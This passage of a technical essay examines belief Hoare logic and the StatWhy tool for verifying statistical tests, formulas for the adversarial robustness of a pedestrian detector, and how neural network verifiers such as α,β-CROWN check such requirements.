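The analyst knows that at least one of three things is true: φ holds, her sample was unluckily far from the population, or the population does not meet the test's requirements. The 2021 definition did not include the third possibility. In this logic, the analyst knows φ, written K φ, when φ holds in every world that matches what she has observed, which is her data and the commands that have run, including the tests. She does not observe the populations. Matching is an equivalence relation between worlds, so K satisfies all the axioms of S5.

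Unlike StatEL, this definition can represent a false alarm. If a treatment has no effect but an unlucky sample gives a p-value of 0.03, the formula K^{≤0.05} φ is true while φ is false. Statistical belief therefore violates axiom T, but it satisfies versions of axioms 4 and 5, because an analyst who has a statistical belief knows that she has it. StatEL with a positive threshold satisfies T but not 4 or 5.

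"Unlucky" is a slightly misleading name for the middle part of the disjunction. Formally, it means that test A gives a p-value of at most ε on y, and that A on y is the only test anyone has run. The analyst can see both facts, so after the test this part, and therefore the whole disjunction, is true in every world she considers possible, including those where φ is true and the sample was ordinary.

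This means that every test produces a belief. If the p-value is 0.8, the analyst "believes" φ with a p-value of 0.8, and she has to decide for herself that this is not worth reporting. It also means that the proof of a single test's postcondition uses only the precondition that nobody ran an earlier test. The other two preconditions, about sampling and prior possibility, are there for a human reader to check. Kawamoto and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation does not use them, but add that the test would not be meaningful without them.

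### The test history and the rules

Each state of a program includes a test history, which lists every test that has run and the dataset it used, including repeats. For each dataset y and test A, a counter h_{y,A} holds the number of times A has run on y. A program cannot read or change these counters, so it cannot erase a test from the history. The 2021 version had no test history. Its definition of belief instead included the condition "this dataset is used in no other test".

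Most of the rules come from ordinary Hoare logic. By the assignment rule, φ is true after v := e if φ with v replaced by e was true before. The rule for a test likewise replaces the variable with the p-value f_A(y), and it also replaces the counter h_{y,A} with h_{y,A} + 1. To show that the counter is 1 after the test, one must therefore show that it was 0 before. Other rules cover sequences of commands, branches, loops and programs that run in parallel.

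From these rules Kawamoto and colleagues derive shortcuts for common situations:

| Tests in the history | Hypothesis | p-value of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| one, with p-value α | φ | α |
| two, with p-values α₁ and α₂ | φ₁ or φ₂ | at most α₁ + α₂ |
| two, with p-values α₁ and α₂ | φ₁ and φ₂ | at most the smaller of α₁ and α₂ |

Suppose 50 patients take each drug and the standard deviation is 10 points of blood pressure, so the standard error of a difference is 2 points. Drug 1 lowers blood pressure by 14 points on average, drug 2 by 7.4 and drug 3 by 9.9. The first Z-statistic, comparing drugs 1 and 2, is 6.6/2 = 3.3, with a p-value of about 0.001, so the program continues. The second, comparing drugs 1 and 3, is 4.1/2 = 2.05, with a p-value of about 0.04.

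The proof goes through the program step by step. After the first test, the history contains one entry and the analyst believes, with a p-value of 0.001, that drugs 1 and 2 differ. In the branch that continues, the history grows to two entries, and it follows from the rule for "and" that she believes, with a p-value of at most 0.001, that drug 1 differs from both other drugs. In the branch that stops, the postcondition requires nothing, because it applies only if she believes, with a p-value of at most 0.05, that drugs 1 and 2 differ.

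That opening condition also causes a problem in the other branch. It refers to a belief from the first test alone, which requires a history containing only that test. Once the second test has run, the condition is false (unless she knew the answer already), so the postcondition is trivially true. The proof does derive the combined belief, so the postcondition only needs to begin with the stored number, "if α₁₂ < 0.05", instead of the belief.

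Two theorems establish that the rules are sound and relatively complete with respect to the model. Soundness means that every triple one can derive is valid. Relative completeness means that every valid triple can be derived if one may use any true statement of the assertion language without proving it. This condition is needed because the assertions include arithmetic, which has no complete proof system. The same authors had claimed only soundness for the 2021 version.

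No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary triple is derivable, because it would also have to decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The obstacle is limited, because many test programs have no loops and a simple fragment of the assertion language is decidable.

Neither theorem states how often the analyst's beliefs are true. The model assigns no probabilities to the samples that could occur when the program runs. The guarantee that a test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time comes from statistics, and the logic takes the p-value as given.

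### Ten metrics and one reported success

Suppose a company compares a new pedestrian detector with the old one on ten metrics, such as recall in snow, recall at night and precision in cities. The p-value for recall in snow is 0.03, and the other nine range from 0.11 to 0.90. The company announces an improvement in snow and reports the p-value of 0.03. If the new detector is no better on any metric and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value is 0.05 or less is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

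Kawamoto and colleagues analyse the version with two tests. With ten tests, the program runs them all and then sets α to the smallest p-value. To justify the announcement, one would have to prove that, after the program runs, the analyst has the belief K^{≤α} φᵢ from test i alone for at least one metric i.

The attempted proof fails because the required postcondition contradicts the test history. Assume that she did not already know that the new detector is better on some metric, or that some test's requirements fail. Then a belief based on test i alone requires the formula "unlucky" to be true for that test, which happens only if test i is the only test in the history. But the rule for tests has added one to a counter ten times, so the history contains ten tests. Since the logic is sound, no other derivation exists.

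The analyst can prove a weaker claim, that the new detector is better on at least one of the ten metrics, with a p-value of at most the sum of the ten individual p-values. This bound holds however the tests depend on each other. If the ten p-values add up to at most 0.05, the smallest is at most 0.005. When no metric has improved, the chance that at least one p-value is that small is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05.

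The sum here is 4.55, which is uninformative because every p-value is at most 1. Kawamoto and colleagues call their rule Bonferroni's method, but the usual Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.3. The difference matters when there is a real improvement. If the p-value for snow were 0.0001, the usual correction would give 0.001, which is strong evidence, but the sum would still be above 4.5. An analyst could avoid this problem by defining "the smallest of ten p-values" as the statistic of a single test with its own null distribution.

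The logic's use of the history can also be too strict. Suppose the company had announced in advance that recall in snow was the metric it cared about, and ran the other nine tests out of curiosity. Many statisticians would let it report the p-value of 0.03 unchanged. The logic does not allow a belief based on one test alone if the history contains any other test, and it has no formula for expressing which hypothesis the analyst chose beforehand.

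An analyst can also cheat without the history showing it, because the history lists only runs of the test command, and a program may do other arithmetic on the data. She can compute the ten differences between the detectors, divide each by its standard error, pick the metric with the largest result, and run the test command only on that metric. The history then contains a single entry, so the postcondition that could not be proved in the logic before can now be proved, although her chance of a false success is still 40%. To prevent this, the history would have to record every use of the data that influenced the choice of test.

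### The smaller of two p-values

In the drug example, the rule for "and" combined p-values of 0.001 and 0.04 into 0.001. The usual rule for claiming that both effects are real takes the larger value, 0.04. Its null hypothesis is that drug 1 has the same effect as at least one of the other drugs, so each comparison must pass its own test, as with a conjunction of requirements.

The minimum comes from a different null hypothesis. Kawamoto and colleagues define the combined test's null hypothesis as the conjunction of the two separate ones: drug 1 has the same effect as drug 2 *and* the same effect as drug 3. Both their 2021 version and the later one compute the probability, assuming both hypotheses are true, that both statistics would be at least as extreme as those observed. This probability is at most the smaller p-value, because two events are never more likely to happen together than either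 is to happen at all. The 2021 version multiplies the two null distributions, as if the tests were independent. The later version allows any dependence, which is necessary in the example because both comparisons use the same patients for drug 1.

The inequality is correct, but it leaves out the case in which only one null hypothesis is true. Suppose drug 1 is 6.6 points better than drug 2 but has the same effect as drug 3. The first test then gives a p-value below 0.05 in about 91% of trials. In those trials, the program runs the second test, and the rule gives a belief in both differences at the 0.05 level whatever the second p-value is. For example, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.9, the analyst can prove a belief that drug 1 differs from both other drugs, with a p-value of at most 0.001.

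The smaller of two p-values is not itself a valid p-value, even when both null hypotheses are true. If the tests are independent, it is 0.05 or less in 9.75% of trials, almost twice the permitted 5%.

With ten metrics, the stronger claim gets a smaller p-value than the weaker one, which is absurd. By repeating the rule for "and", the company could prove a belief that its new detector is better on *all ten* metrics, with a p-value of at most 0.03. But it could not prove a useful belief that the detector is better on *at least one* metric, because the p-values add up to 4.55.

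The soundness theorem does not rule this out, because it shows only that the rules agree with the model, and the model defines the p-value of a combined test by the calculation above. Kawamoto and colleagues attribute their rule to statistics textbooks and warn that mathematics alone does not ensure that testing methods are valid. Until someone corrects the definition, a careful analyst can report the larger p-value. The logic allows this, since a p-value of at most 0.001 is also at most 0.04, but does not require it.

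### StatWhy

*StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, 2024) turned the logic, previously applied only to small examples on paper, into a software tool. The tool checks programs written in OCaml, a language popular with researchers in formal verification. The user annotates her program with a "requires" clause containing the preconditions and an "ensures" clause containing the conclusion she wants to draw.

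Suppose an engineer uses a t-test to check whether a detector's average response time differs from 1.0 second. Her only precondition is that her measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. Her postcondition is that she gains a statistical belief in a difference, with the p-value that the test returns. StatWhy fails to verify this program because the t-test has further requirements. Verification succeeds once she adds three more preconditions: that the test history is empty, that the average might be below 1.0, and that it might be above 1.0.

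StatWhy translates the program and its annotations into the language of Why3, an existing platform for program verification. Why3 generates verification conditions, which are logical formulas that must be true for the program to meet its specification. Automatic theorem provers such as CVC5 and Z3 then try to prove them. If a condition remains unproved, the user can click on it and see, for example, that nothing in the annotations implies a normal distribution.

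Several of StatWhy's examples involve choosing between similar tests. A paired t-test suits two measurements on the same subjects, and an unpaired one suits independent groups. Student's t-test assumes that the two groups have equal variances, while Welch's does not. In each case, StatWhy compares the annotations with the requirements of the test that the program calls.

Another example runs a t-test on two datasets and reports the smaller p-value. StatWhy computes the correct p-value from the history and cannot prove that the reported one equals it. It does accept the claim that the combined p-value is at most the sum of the two. For conjunctions, however, Kawamoto and colleagues give the same bound as before, the smaller of the two p-values. A program that reports 0.001 for the two drug comparisons should therefore pass.

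StatWhy is fast enough for everyday use. On Apple's M2 Max, a 2023 laptop chip, it took about 9 seconds to verify programs with two to ten hypotheses, whether joined by "or" or "and". For Tukey's test, which compares every pair of groups, the time rose from 0.37 seconds for two groups to 16.4 seconds for seven groups, which require 21 comparisons. These times don't depend on the amount of data, because StatWhy analyzes the program without running it.

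As of 2024, StatWhy supported only part of OCaml. Its developers planned to add Python, the language in which most evaluations of machine-learning models are written, as well as power analyses, interval estimates and methods that control the proportion of false discoveries. StatWhy assumes that the functions that compute the p-values are correct, and users can exclude parts of a program from verification.

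A larger limitation is that StatWhy can't check whether an annotation is true. When it reports that the assumption of a normal distribution is missing, the quickest way to get a successful verification is to type in the assumption. Kawamoto and colleagues present this message as a reminder to check the requirement by other means, which helps an analyst who forgot. It doesn't stop an analyst who has already tried nine metrics in a different program from declaring that her test history is empty.

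### Assumptions that no proof can check

Response times can violate the annotation. They are often skewed, with a few very slow responses, so a normal distribution may fit them badly. If the engineer took 200 measurements in a row on a warming processor, each one resembles the one before, so they are not independent draws. StatWhy would still verify her program, as would a person checking the proof by hand, because the derivation is correct and only the precondition is false.

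In the formal model, a dataset counts as sampled from a population if the world's past contains a step that drew it independently from that population. In practice, an analyst has to establish this from facts outside the program, such as who chose the photographs, how, and whether they discarded any, and more data of the same kind won't establish it. She can plot the data or test them for normality, but the test has assumptions of its own, and passing it does not prove that the population is normal.

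The statistical belief is a disjunction that includes "or the requirements fail", so when they do fail, it is true whatever the data look like. But the analyst cares about φ. To get from the disjunction to φ, she must rule out both that the requirements fail and that the sample was unlucky, and the test addresses only the unlucky sample.

### Is the belief justified?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Internalists hold that a person must have reasons for the belief that she can grasp herself. Externalists hold that the belief only needs the right kind of origin, which for reliabilists means a reliable process. Otsuka (2021), in *Why does statistics matter to philosophy?*, classifies hypothesis testing as externalist. A test resembles a medical instrument, which justifies a diagnosis because it is rarely wrong, even if the doctor cannot explain how it works.

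On Otsuka's account, Bayesian statistics corresponds to internalism because the analyst derives the probability of a hypothesis from her own premises by an explicit rule. The matching difficulty is that somebody must justify the prior probabilities she starts with. Belief Hoare logic can also represent some Bayesian tests, but only by computing a p-value for them.

Reliability depends on how one describes the process, which philosophers call the generality problem. The company's p-value of 0.03 can be accurately described as the result of a test of recall in snow, a process with a false-alarm rate of 5%, or as the result of trying ten metrics and reporting the best, a process with a rate of 40%. Belief Hoare logic in effect uses the second description, because its test history includes every test in the program. However, the history leaves out any tests that the analyst ran elsewhere.

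Low error rates also don't guarantee that most of the resulting beliefs are true. Suppose a company tests 100 changes to its detector, of which 10 are real improvements, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. It will announce about 8 real improvements and 4.5 false ones, so about 36% of its announcements will be wrong. If only 2 of the changes were real improvements, about three quarters would be wrong. The precondition that an improvement is possible holds in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how likely an improvement is.

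The logic is externalist about sampling. It requires the test's assumptions to be true but doesn't require the analyst to know that they are. Kawamoto and colleagues chose this because analysts usually know too little about the population. If one analyst draws her photographs at random and another unknowingly receives a biased selection, they can run the same program and get the same p-value but differ in whether their conclusions are justified, without being able to tell.

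Otsuka attributes part of the crisis over irreproducible research to this feature of testing. He argues that when software turns data into a verdict, its users stop examining the assumptions behind it, and he concludes that analysts can't leave those assumptions entirely to the procedure. Belief Hoare logic helps by requiring the analyst to write the assumptions down, so that a reviewer can dispute specific ones. For the comparison in snow, the reviewer could ask for the sampling plan, the number of different people in the photographs, and the results on the other nine metrics.

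## Robustness as knowledge that survives disturbed inputs

A statistical test supports claims about photographs drawn from the same population as the test data, but not about photographs that somebody has altered. Kawamoto cites a well-known example by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, whose classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda but labelled it "gibbon" after they added noise too faint for people to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Robustness requirements limit how much a classifier's performance may decline when its inputs change by a bounded amount.

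The strongest requirement Kawamoto considers is "total correctness", under which the classifier reaches the required recall in every possible world. He sets it aside because nobody could test it, but a more serious problem is that no classifier could meet it, not even the reference labeller H. One possible world is a dataset without pedestrians, where a recall formula is false because its condition selects no rows. Kawamoto's robustness requirements cover only the worlds close to the test dataset.

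### The largest move between two datasets

To measure how close two datasets of photographs are, we first need a distance d between two photographs. A common choice is the L² distance, which squares the difference at each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Many researchers treat such distances as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, but they work poorly for some changes. For example, turning a photograph by one degree alters almost every pixel, even though the photograph looks nearly the same to a person.

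For two datasets of equal size, pair each photograph in the first with one in the second and note the largest distance within any pair. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest value that this largest distance can take:

W_d(μ, μ′) = min over all pairings of max d(v, v′), where the maximum runs over the paired photographs v and v′.

(In general, a pairing may split one photograph's share of the dataset among several others. Mathematicians call this a coupling.)

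Suppose a dataset contains three photographs that differ only in brightness, with values of 10, 20 and 30. Its distance from a dataset with values of 12, 21 and 33 is 3. Its distance from one with values of 10, 20 and 90 is 60, although two of the three photographs are unchanged. By contrast, total variation, the measure in the fairness formulas, is 1 in the first case, because the datasets have no photograph in common, and 1/3 in the second.

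Kawamoto makes world w′ accessible from w when W_d(σ_w(x), σ_w′(x)) ≤ ε. K_ε φ is then true if φ holds for every dataset obtained by changing each photograph by at most ε.

The limit applies to each photograph separately. A limit on the average change would let an attacker leave 990 of 1,000 photographs unchanged and change the other ten by up to 100ε each. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that such limits, which correspond to the other Wasserstein distances, give a requirement at least as strict for the same ε.

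### Recall under noise

The robustness requirement for the pedestrian detector is

K_ε (ped ⊃ P_I alarm),

which is K_ε in front of the recall formula. It requires recall to stay in the interval I for every dataset within distance ε. By axiom T, it implies ordinary recall, because the test dataset has distance 0 from itself and so is one of the datasets that K_ε covers.

To see what the formula measures, suppose an engineer could find out how noise of size ε affects each of the 1,000 test photographs:

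| Photographs | Number | What the noise can do |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian, detected | 170 | nothing |
| pedestrian, detected | 12 | make the detector miss a pedestrian whom H still sees |
| pedestrian, detected | 8 | hide the pedestrian from H and the detector together |
| pedestrian, missed | 10 | nothing |
| no pedestrian, false alarm | 40 | nothing |
| no pedestrian, no alarm | 60 | trigger a false alarm |
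| no pedestrian, no alarm | 700 | nothing |

Without noise, recall is 190/200 = 0.95. An attacker can add noise that turns 12 detections into misses and hides the pedestrians in 8 other photographs where the model had detected them. Those 8 photographs no longer count, because the formula applies its condition after the noise. The worst recall is therefore 170/192 ≈ 0.885.

Kawamoto first considered a formula with the condition in front of K. For pandas, it requires that no disturbed version of a panda photograph gets the label "gibbon":

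h_panda ⊃ K_ε P_0 ψ_gibbon.

He rejected it because it allows no errors, and because a person may not recognise the disturbed image as a panda either. Replacing P_0 with a wider interval solves the first problem, so only the second is a reason to move the condition.

Many researchers judge correctness by the original label. For instance, *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) defines adversarial risk as the highest probability, over an ∞-Wasserstein ball, that the classifier's answer differs from the label the input had before the disturbance. The corresponding formula for the detector is ped ⊃ K_ε P_I alarm. By this standard, the 8 hidden pedestrians count as misses and the worst recall is 170/200 = 0.85. The detector would therefore meet a recall requirement of 0.88 under Kawamoto's formula but not under this one. In *The Many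 Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) observe that the literature contains numerous subtly different definitions of adversarial risk, not all of which are rigorous.

If ε is so small that no disturbance changes H's label, the two formulas agree. Otherwise, the original label seems the better standard for a car, because a pedestrian whom noise has hidden from the camera is still on the road. It also simplifies the statistics, because each pedestrian photograph passes if the detector raises an alarm for every version of it and fails otherwise. The exact binomial bound then applies as it did to ordinary recall, and 170 passes out of 200 give a 95% lower bound of about 0.80 on the pass rate in the population.

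### When noise removes every pedestrian

A conditional formula is false when no row of the dataset meets its condition. This is a problem within the scope of K_ε, where the attacker chooses the dataset. If ε is large enough for the attacker to hide the pedestrian in every photograph, one accessible world contains no pedestrians. The conditional is false in that world, so the robustness formula is false for every classifier.

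Adding the empty case as an exception helps a little:

K_ε (P_0 ped ∨ (ped ⊃ P_I alarm)).

But an attacker who can hide every pedestrian can also hide all except one that the detector misses, which makes recall 0. For large ε, a single miss therefore violates the amended formula, whatever positive recall the developers meant to require. Putting the condition in front of K_ε avoids both problems, because the attacker then cannot change which photographs count.

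### One photograph or a whole dataset

Kawamoto defines robustness for single inputs before he gives the formula. His definition requires that, for every input v in the test dataset and every disturbed version ṽ within distance ε,

Pr[C(ṽ) = ℓ | H(ṽ) = ℓ] > 1 − δ.

The formula with I = [1 − δ, 1] does not express this definition, although he claims it does. His classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so for a single ṽ that H labels ℓ, the probability is 1 if the classifier agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The definition therefore forbids even one miss, whatever value δ has between 0 and 1. The detector violates the definition even without noise, because it misses 10 pedestrians in the original photographs. Yet the formula is true with δ = 0.15, since recall never falls below 0.885.

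The proof wrongly starts with one disturbed input and then evaluates the probability over the whole disturbed dataset. The simplest correction is to define robustness as a rate over each disturbed dataset, which the formula measures. The definition also has a smaller error. Its ">" should be "≥" to match the interval, because for δ = 0 it requires a probability above 1.

The worst accuracy over nearby datasets can be computed correctly from single inputs. Accuracy robustness, K_ε P_I (alarm ↔ ped), limits the error rate in every dataset within distance ε. The highest such error rate is the share of test photographs that have at least one misclassified version within ε. An attacker can reach this rate by replacing each of these photographs with such a version, which keeps the dataset within distance ε. No higher rate is possible, because every accessible dataset comes from changing each photograph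 by at most ε. In the example, the detector and H agree on every version of 170 + 8 + 700 photographs, so the worst accuracy is 0.878.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a general version of this result for average losses and credits its discovery to Gao and colleagues in 2017. The result matters in practice because K_ε refers to infinitely many datasets, which nobody could test one by one. Using the result, a tester only needs to search the images close to each test photograph, although that search is still hard.

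Methods for training robust classifiers use the same idea. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the search over distributions with one for a single map that moves every training sample to its worst position. It also warns that a large enough value of the parameter λ gives the problem a mathematical form that makes this search tractable, but pulls the disturbed samples back towards the originals, so the adversarial risk comes close to the ordinary training error.

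### Targeted and untargeted attacks

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. For a panda that an attacker wants to pass off as a gibbon, the two requirements are:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Targeted robustness | K_ε (h_panda ⊃ P_I ¬ψ_gibbon) |
| Untargeted robustness | K_ε (h_panda ⊃ P_I ψ_panda) |

In 2019 Kawamoto correctly stated that untargeted robustness implies targeted robustness for intervals of the form I = [1 − δ, 1]. For example, if the classifier labels at least 90% of the pandas correctly, it labels at most 10% of them as gibbons. In 2020 he extended the claim to every set I of numbers between 0 and 1, but the general claim is false.

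For a counterexample, let I contain only the number 0.9. Take a dataset of 100 pandas that H recognises under any noise up to ε. Suppose the classifier always labels 90 of them "panda", 4 "gibbon" and 6 "lemur", whatever the noise. Recall is exactly 0.9 in every accessible world, so untargeted robustness holds. But the share of pandas that do not get the label "gibbon" is 0.96, which is not in I, so targeted robustness fails. Untargeted robustness does imply targeted robustness if, for every number in I, all larger numbers up to 1 are also in I. The target must also differ from the true label, a condition that the 2020 version omits.

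The converse fails badly when there are many labels. With 1,000 labels, a classifier could mislabel every panda and spread its answers evenly over the 999 wrong labels. Each wrong label would receive about 0.1% of the pandas, so the classifier would meet the targeted requirement with δ = 0.01 for every target, even though its recall would be 0. The two requirements are equivalent for the pedestrian detector because it has only two labels, so only one can be wrong.

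Kawamoto's example for the car uses the single value 0.9, which he reads as a 0.9 probability of detecting a pedestrian under noise. Taken literally, the formula requires a recall of exactly 0.9 in every accessible dataset, so the detector fails even before noise is added, when its recall is 0.95. Writing "at least 0.9" expresses the intended requirement.

### Missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing

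Kawamoto notes that K_ε can precede any of his performance formulas, and that as far as he knew nobody had formalised the resulting properties. His main example is precision robustness, K_ε (alarm ⊃ P_I ped). Recall robustness addresses the danger that a car could miss a pedestrian and hit them. He proposes precision robustness to address the danger that a car could brake suddenly for nothing and be hit from behind.

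In the example, the noise can trigger 60 false alarms on top of the existing 40. It can also silence 20 correct alarms, 12 by causing misses and 8 by hiding the pedestrians. The worst precision is therefore 170/270 = 0.63, compared with 0.826 without noise. Silencing correct alarms lowers precision even though it never makes the car brake unnecessarily. If an attacker could silence every alarm, the precision formula would be false because no rows would contain an alarm.

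Specificity robustness, K_ε (¬ped ⊃ P_I ¬alarm), describes the danger of needless braking more directly. Its worst value is 700/800 = 0.875, and the silenced alarms do not affect it. Developers can require both this and recall robustness and check each separately, even though their worst datasets may differ, because K_ε of a conjunction is equivalent to the conjunction of the two K_ε formulas.

Kawamoto also uses the notation to describe a defence that cleans inputs before the classifier sees them. He writes it as Δ_T K_ε (ped ⊃ P_I alarm), where T is the cleaning. The order of the operators is wrong for this purpose. The formula first cleans the test dataset and then lets the attacker disturb the result, so a filter that removes all noise would do no good. A defence has to act after the attack, which gives

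K_ε Δ_T (ped ⊃ P_I alarm).

Even in this version, H judges the cleaned photographs. If the filter blurs a distant pedestrian so much that H no longer sees them, the detector's failure to detect them does not count as an error.

### Is this knowledge?

If K_ε describes anyone's knowledge, it is again the tester's, not the classifier's. A program that answers "pedestrian" to every input has a recall of 1 under any noise that leaves a pedestrian to detect, yet it has no information about the road. In 2019 Kawamoto read the formula as "we are confident" that φ stays true for data with noise of level ε or less.

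The case for calling this knowledge is that K_ε has the standard form of a knowledge operator, truth in every accessible world. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, concedes that this definition would be circular as an analysis of knowledge, and says that all the epistemology is in the accessibility relation. His models include relations like Kawamoto's, in which axiom 4 fails and someone can know something without knowing that she knows it, so that failure does not disqualify K_ε as knowledge. *Knowledge from Probability* (2021) gives one definition of accessibility for philosophers who accept axiom 4 and another for those who think knowledge requires a margin for error.

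In other situations, ε does limit what someone can tell. Suppose an engineer has only the photographs from a noisy camera and knows that the noise never exceeds ε. She cannot rule out any clean dataset within that distance. If recall is above 0.88 on every such dataset, she can conclude that it is above 0.88 on the clean photographs, which she has never seen. This is the same kind of reasoning as in the card game.

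Usually, however, ε is a limit the developers have chosen for how much an attacker may change the input, and the tester can see differences much smaller than ε. In *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Imprecise Observation*, Baltag and van Benthem argue that we should distinguish between two worlds being close and an observer being unable to rule one of them out. In their version of Williamson's tree example, the tree is 666 inches tall, and an observer with a 25-inch margin of error estimates 665. He concludes that the height is between 640 and 690 inches, so he can rule out 691, even though it is within 25 inches of the true height.

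The tester can know φ when K_ε φ is false, and K_ε φ can be true when nobody has any evidence for it. She has counted the detector's answers on the original photographs, so she knows that recall on them is exactly 0.95. K_ε (ped ⊃ P_0.95 alarm) is still false, because noise can change the recall. K_ε (ped ⊃ P_≥0.88 alarm) is true of her detector even if nobody has examined how it responds to noise.

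Someone defending the word "knowledge" can answer each point. The formula could be about the photographs that the car will receive in use, which the tester has not seen. Epistemic logic also assumes ideal knowers, who know every consequence of what they know. Since the classifier is the same in every world, an ideal tester would know how it responds to each input.

The second answer assumes away the main difficulty. Williamson considers the idealisation harmless for his argument, because better logic would not help a person with poor eyesight. But a tester of a neural network can inspect every pixel and every weight, and may still be unable to work out what the network does with all the inputs near a photograph.

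Repeated use of the operator also describes noise better than it describes knowledge. K_ε K_ε φ requires φ to survive two successive disturbances of size ε, which can total 2ε. A detector may well survive one and fail after two. *Inexact Knowledge with Introspection* gives a semantics that restores axioms 4 and 5 without changing the accessibility relation. That may suit human knowledge, but it would make surviving one disturbance imply surviving a second, which is false of detectors.

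It therefore seems more accurate to call K_ε a quantifier over a neighbourhood. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* connects a distance between worlds with another operator of Williamson's, which stands for "clearly". That reading suits robustness quite well, because a detector clearly meets a requirement if it would still meet it after any small change to the data. To turn this into knowledge about the photographs a car will receive, the tester needs two things that the formula does not supply: a proof or other good evidence that the formula is true, and grounds for believing that disturbances on the road will keep the photographs within ε of ones like those she tested.

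## Checking a requirement that covers infinitely many inputs

The robustness requirement for the pedestrian detector, K_ε (ped ⊃ P_I alarm), covers every dataset within distance ε of the test dataset. Kawamoto concedes that nobody can test such a formula in practical time unless the model has only a few worlds. Even a single image has too many possible versions to test one by one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If noise may raise or lower each number by one or leave it unchanged, the image has more than 10 to the power of 1,465 versions.

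### One problem for each photograph

As with accuracy, the tester can work out the worst case one photograph at a time instead of listing datasets. For recall, she must also assume that H gives every version of a photograph within distance ε the same label as the original. Suppose the developers measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ distance) and choose an ε small enough for the assumption to hold. The detector finds 190 of the 200 pedestrians in the test dataset. Suppose this new kind of noise can turn 15 of those detections into misses.

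We assumed that the attacker cannot change which photographs count, so the argument for accuracy also applies to recall. The detector finds the pedestrian in every version of each of 175 photographs, and an attacker can make it miss the pedestrian in all 15 vulnerable ones at once. The worst recall is therefore 175/200 = 0.875, the share of pedestrian photographs whose whole neighbourhood the detector classifies correctly.

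The assumption must hold for the other 800 photographs too. If noise could make H see a pedestrian in 10 of them and the detector missed all 10, recall could fall to 175/210 = 0.833.

Other measures work the same way. Worst-case specificity requires one check for each photograph without a pedestrian, and worst-case precision combines the two counts.

The requirement on infinitely many datasets thus becomes 190 separate problems, one for each detected pedestrian. For a photograph v, the question is whether any input x satisfies

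|xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and f_none(x) ≥ f_ped(x),

where f_ped and f_none are the network's scores for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Such an x is a counterexample. If none exists, the photograph passes.

Programs that answer such questions are called neural network verifiers, and their developers have compared them every year since 2020 in a competition, VNN-COMP. The latest round had 13 tools from 11 teams (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

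### Why exact search is hard

Most of the networks in the competition consist largely of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) from a weighted sum z of their inputs. Each unit is "off" when z is negative and "on" otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly check whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. But there are usually too many patterns to check one by one. One of the competition's standard benchmarks, ACAS Xu, consists of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and therefore 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

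A cleverer search can skip most patterns, but there is probably no method that is fast for every ReLU network, because the problem is NP-complete. To see why, consider 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a statement such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

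outputs 0 when this clause is true and 1 when it is false. We can build one such unit for each clause and add up their outputs. We also need to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. For each variable a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input for which both totals are 0 solves the 3-SAT problem, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT. (The problem is no harder than NP, because anyone who knows the right pattern of units can find the counterexample quickly.)

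NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, encoded with one hidden unit for each clause and two for each variable. Four tools solved all of them.

### Bounds and splitting

The best tools calculate limits on what the network can output and split the problem only when those limits are too loose. A tiny network is enough to explain how. Its input t is a change in brightness between −1 and 1, and its lead of "pedestrian" over "no pedestrian" is

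m = 1.5 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

The photograph passes if m is always positive. The simplest method follows intervals through the network. Each of the two units outputs a value between 0 and 1, so m is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to show that m is always positive, because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which cannot happen.

A better method bounds each unit by a linear function of its input. If z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, then

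ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the two units this gives (1 + t)/2 and (1 − t)/2. Their sum is 1 for every t, so m is at least 0.5 and the photograph passes. The linear bounds succeed because they preserve each unit's dependence on t.

In a large network, even linear bounds can be too loose. The verifier can then split the problem by considering a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately, a method called branch and bound. In the example, splitting at t = 0 would have made the interval method's bound tight enough. The second unit outputs 0 when t is positive, and the first unit does when t is negative, so m is at least 0.5 in both cases. But each split can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially.

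The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It adjusts the slopes of the bounds to make them as tight as possible and handles many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. A much simpler entry, SuperSimple, looks for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries linear bounds, and stops if neither settles the problem. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. The difference is not due to branch and bound alone, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

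### What "unknown" means

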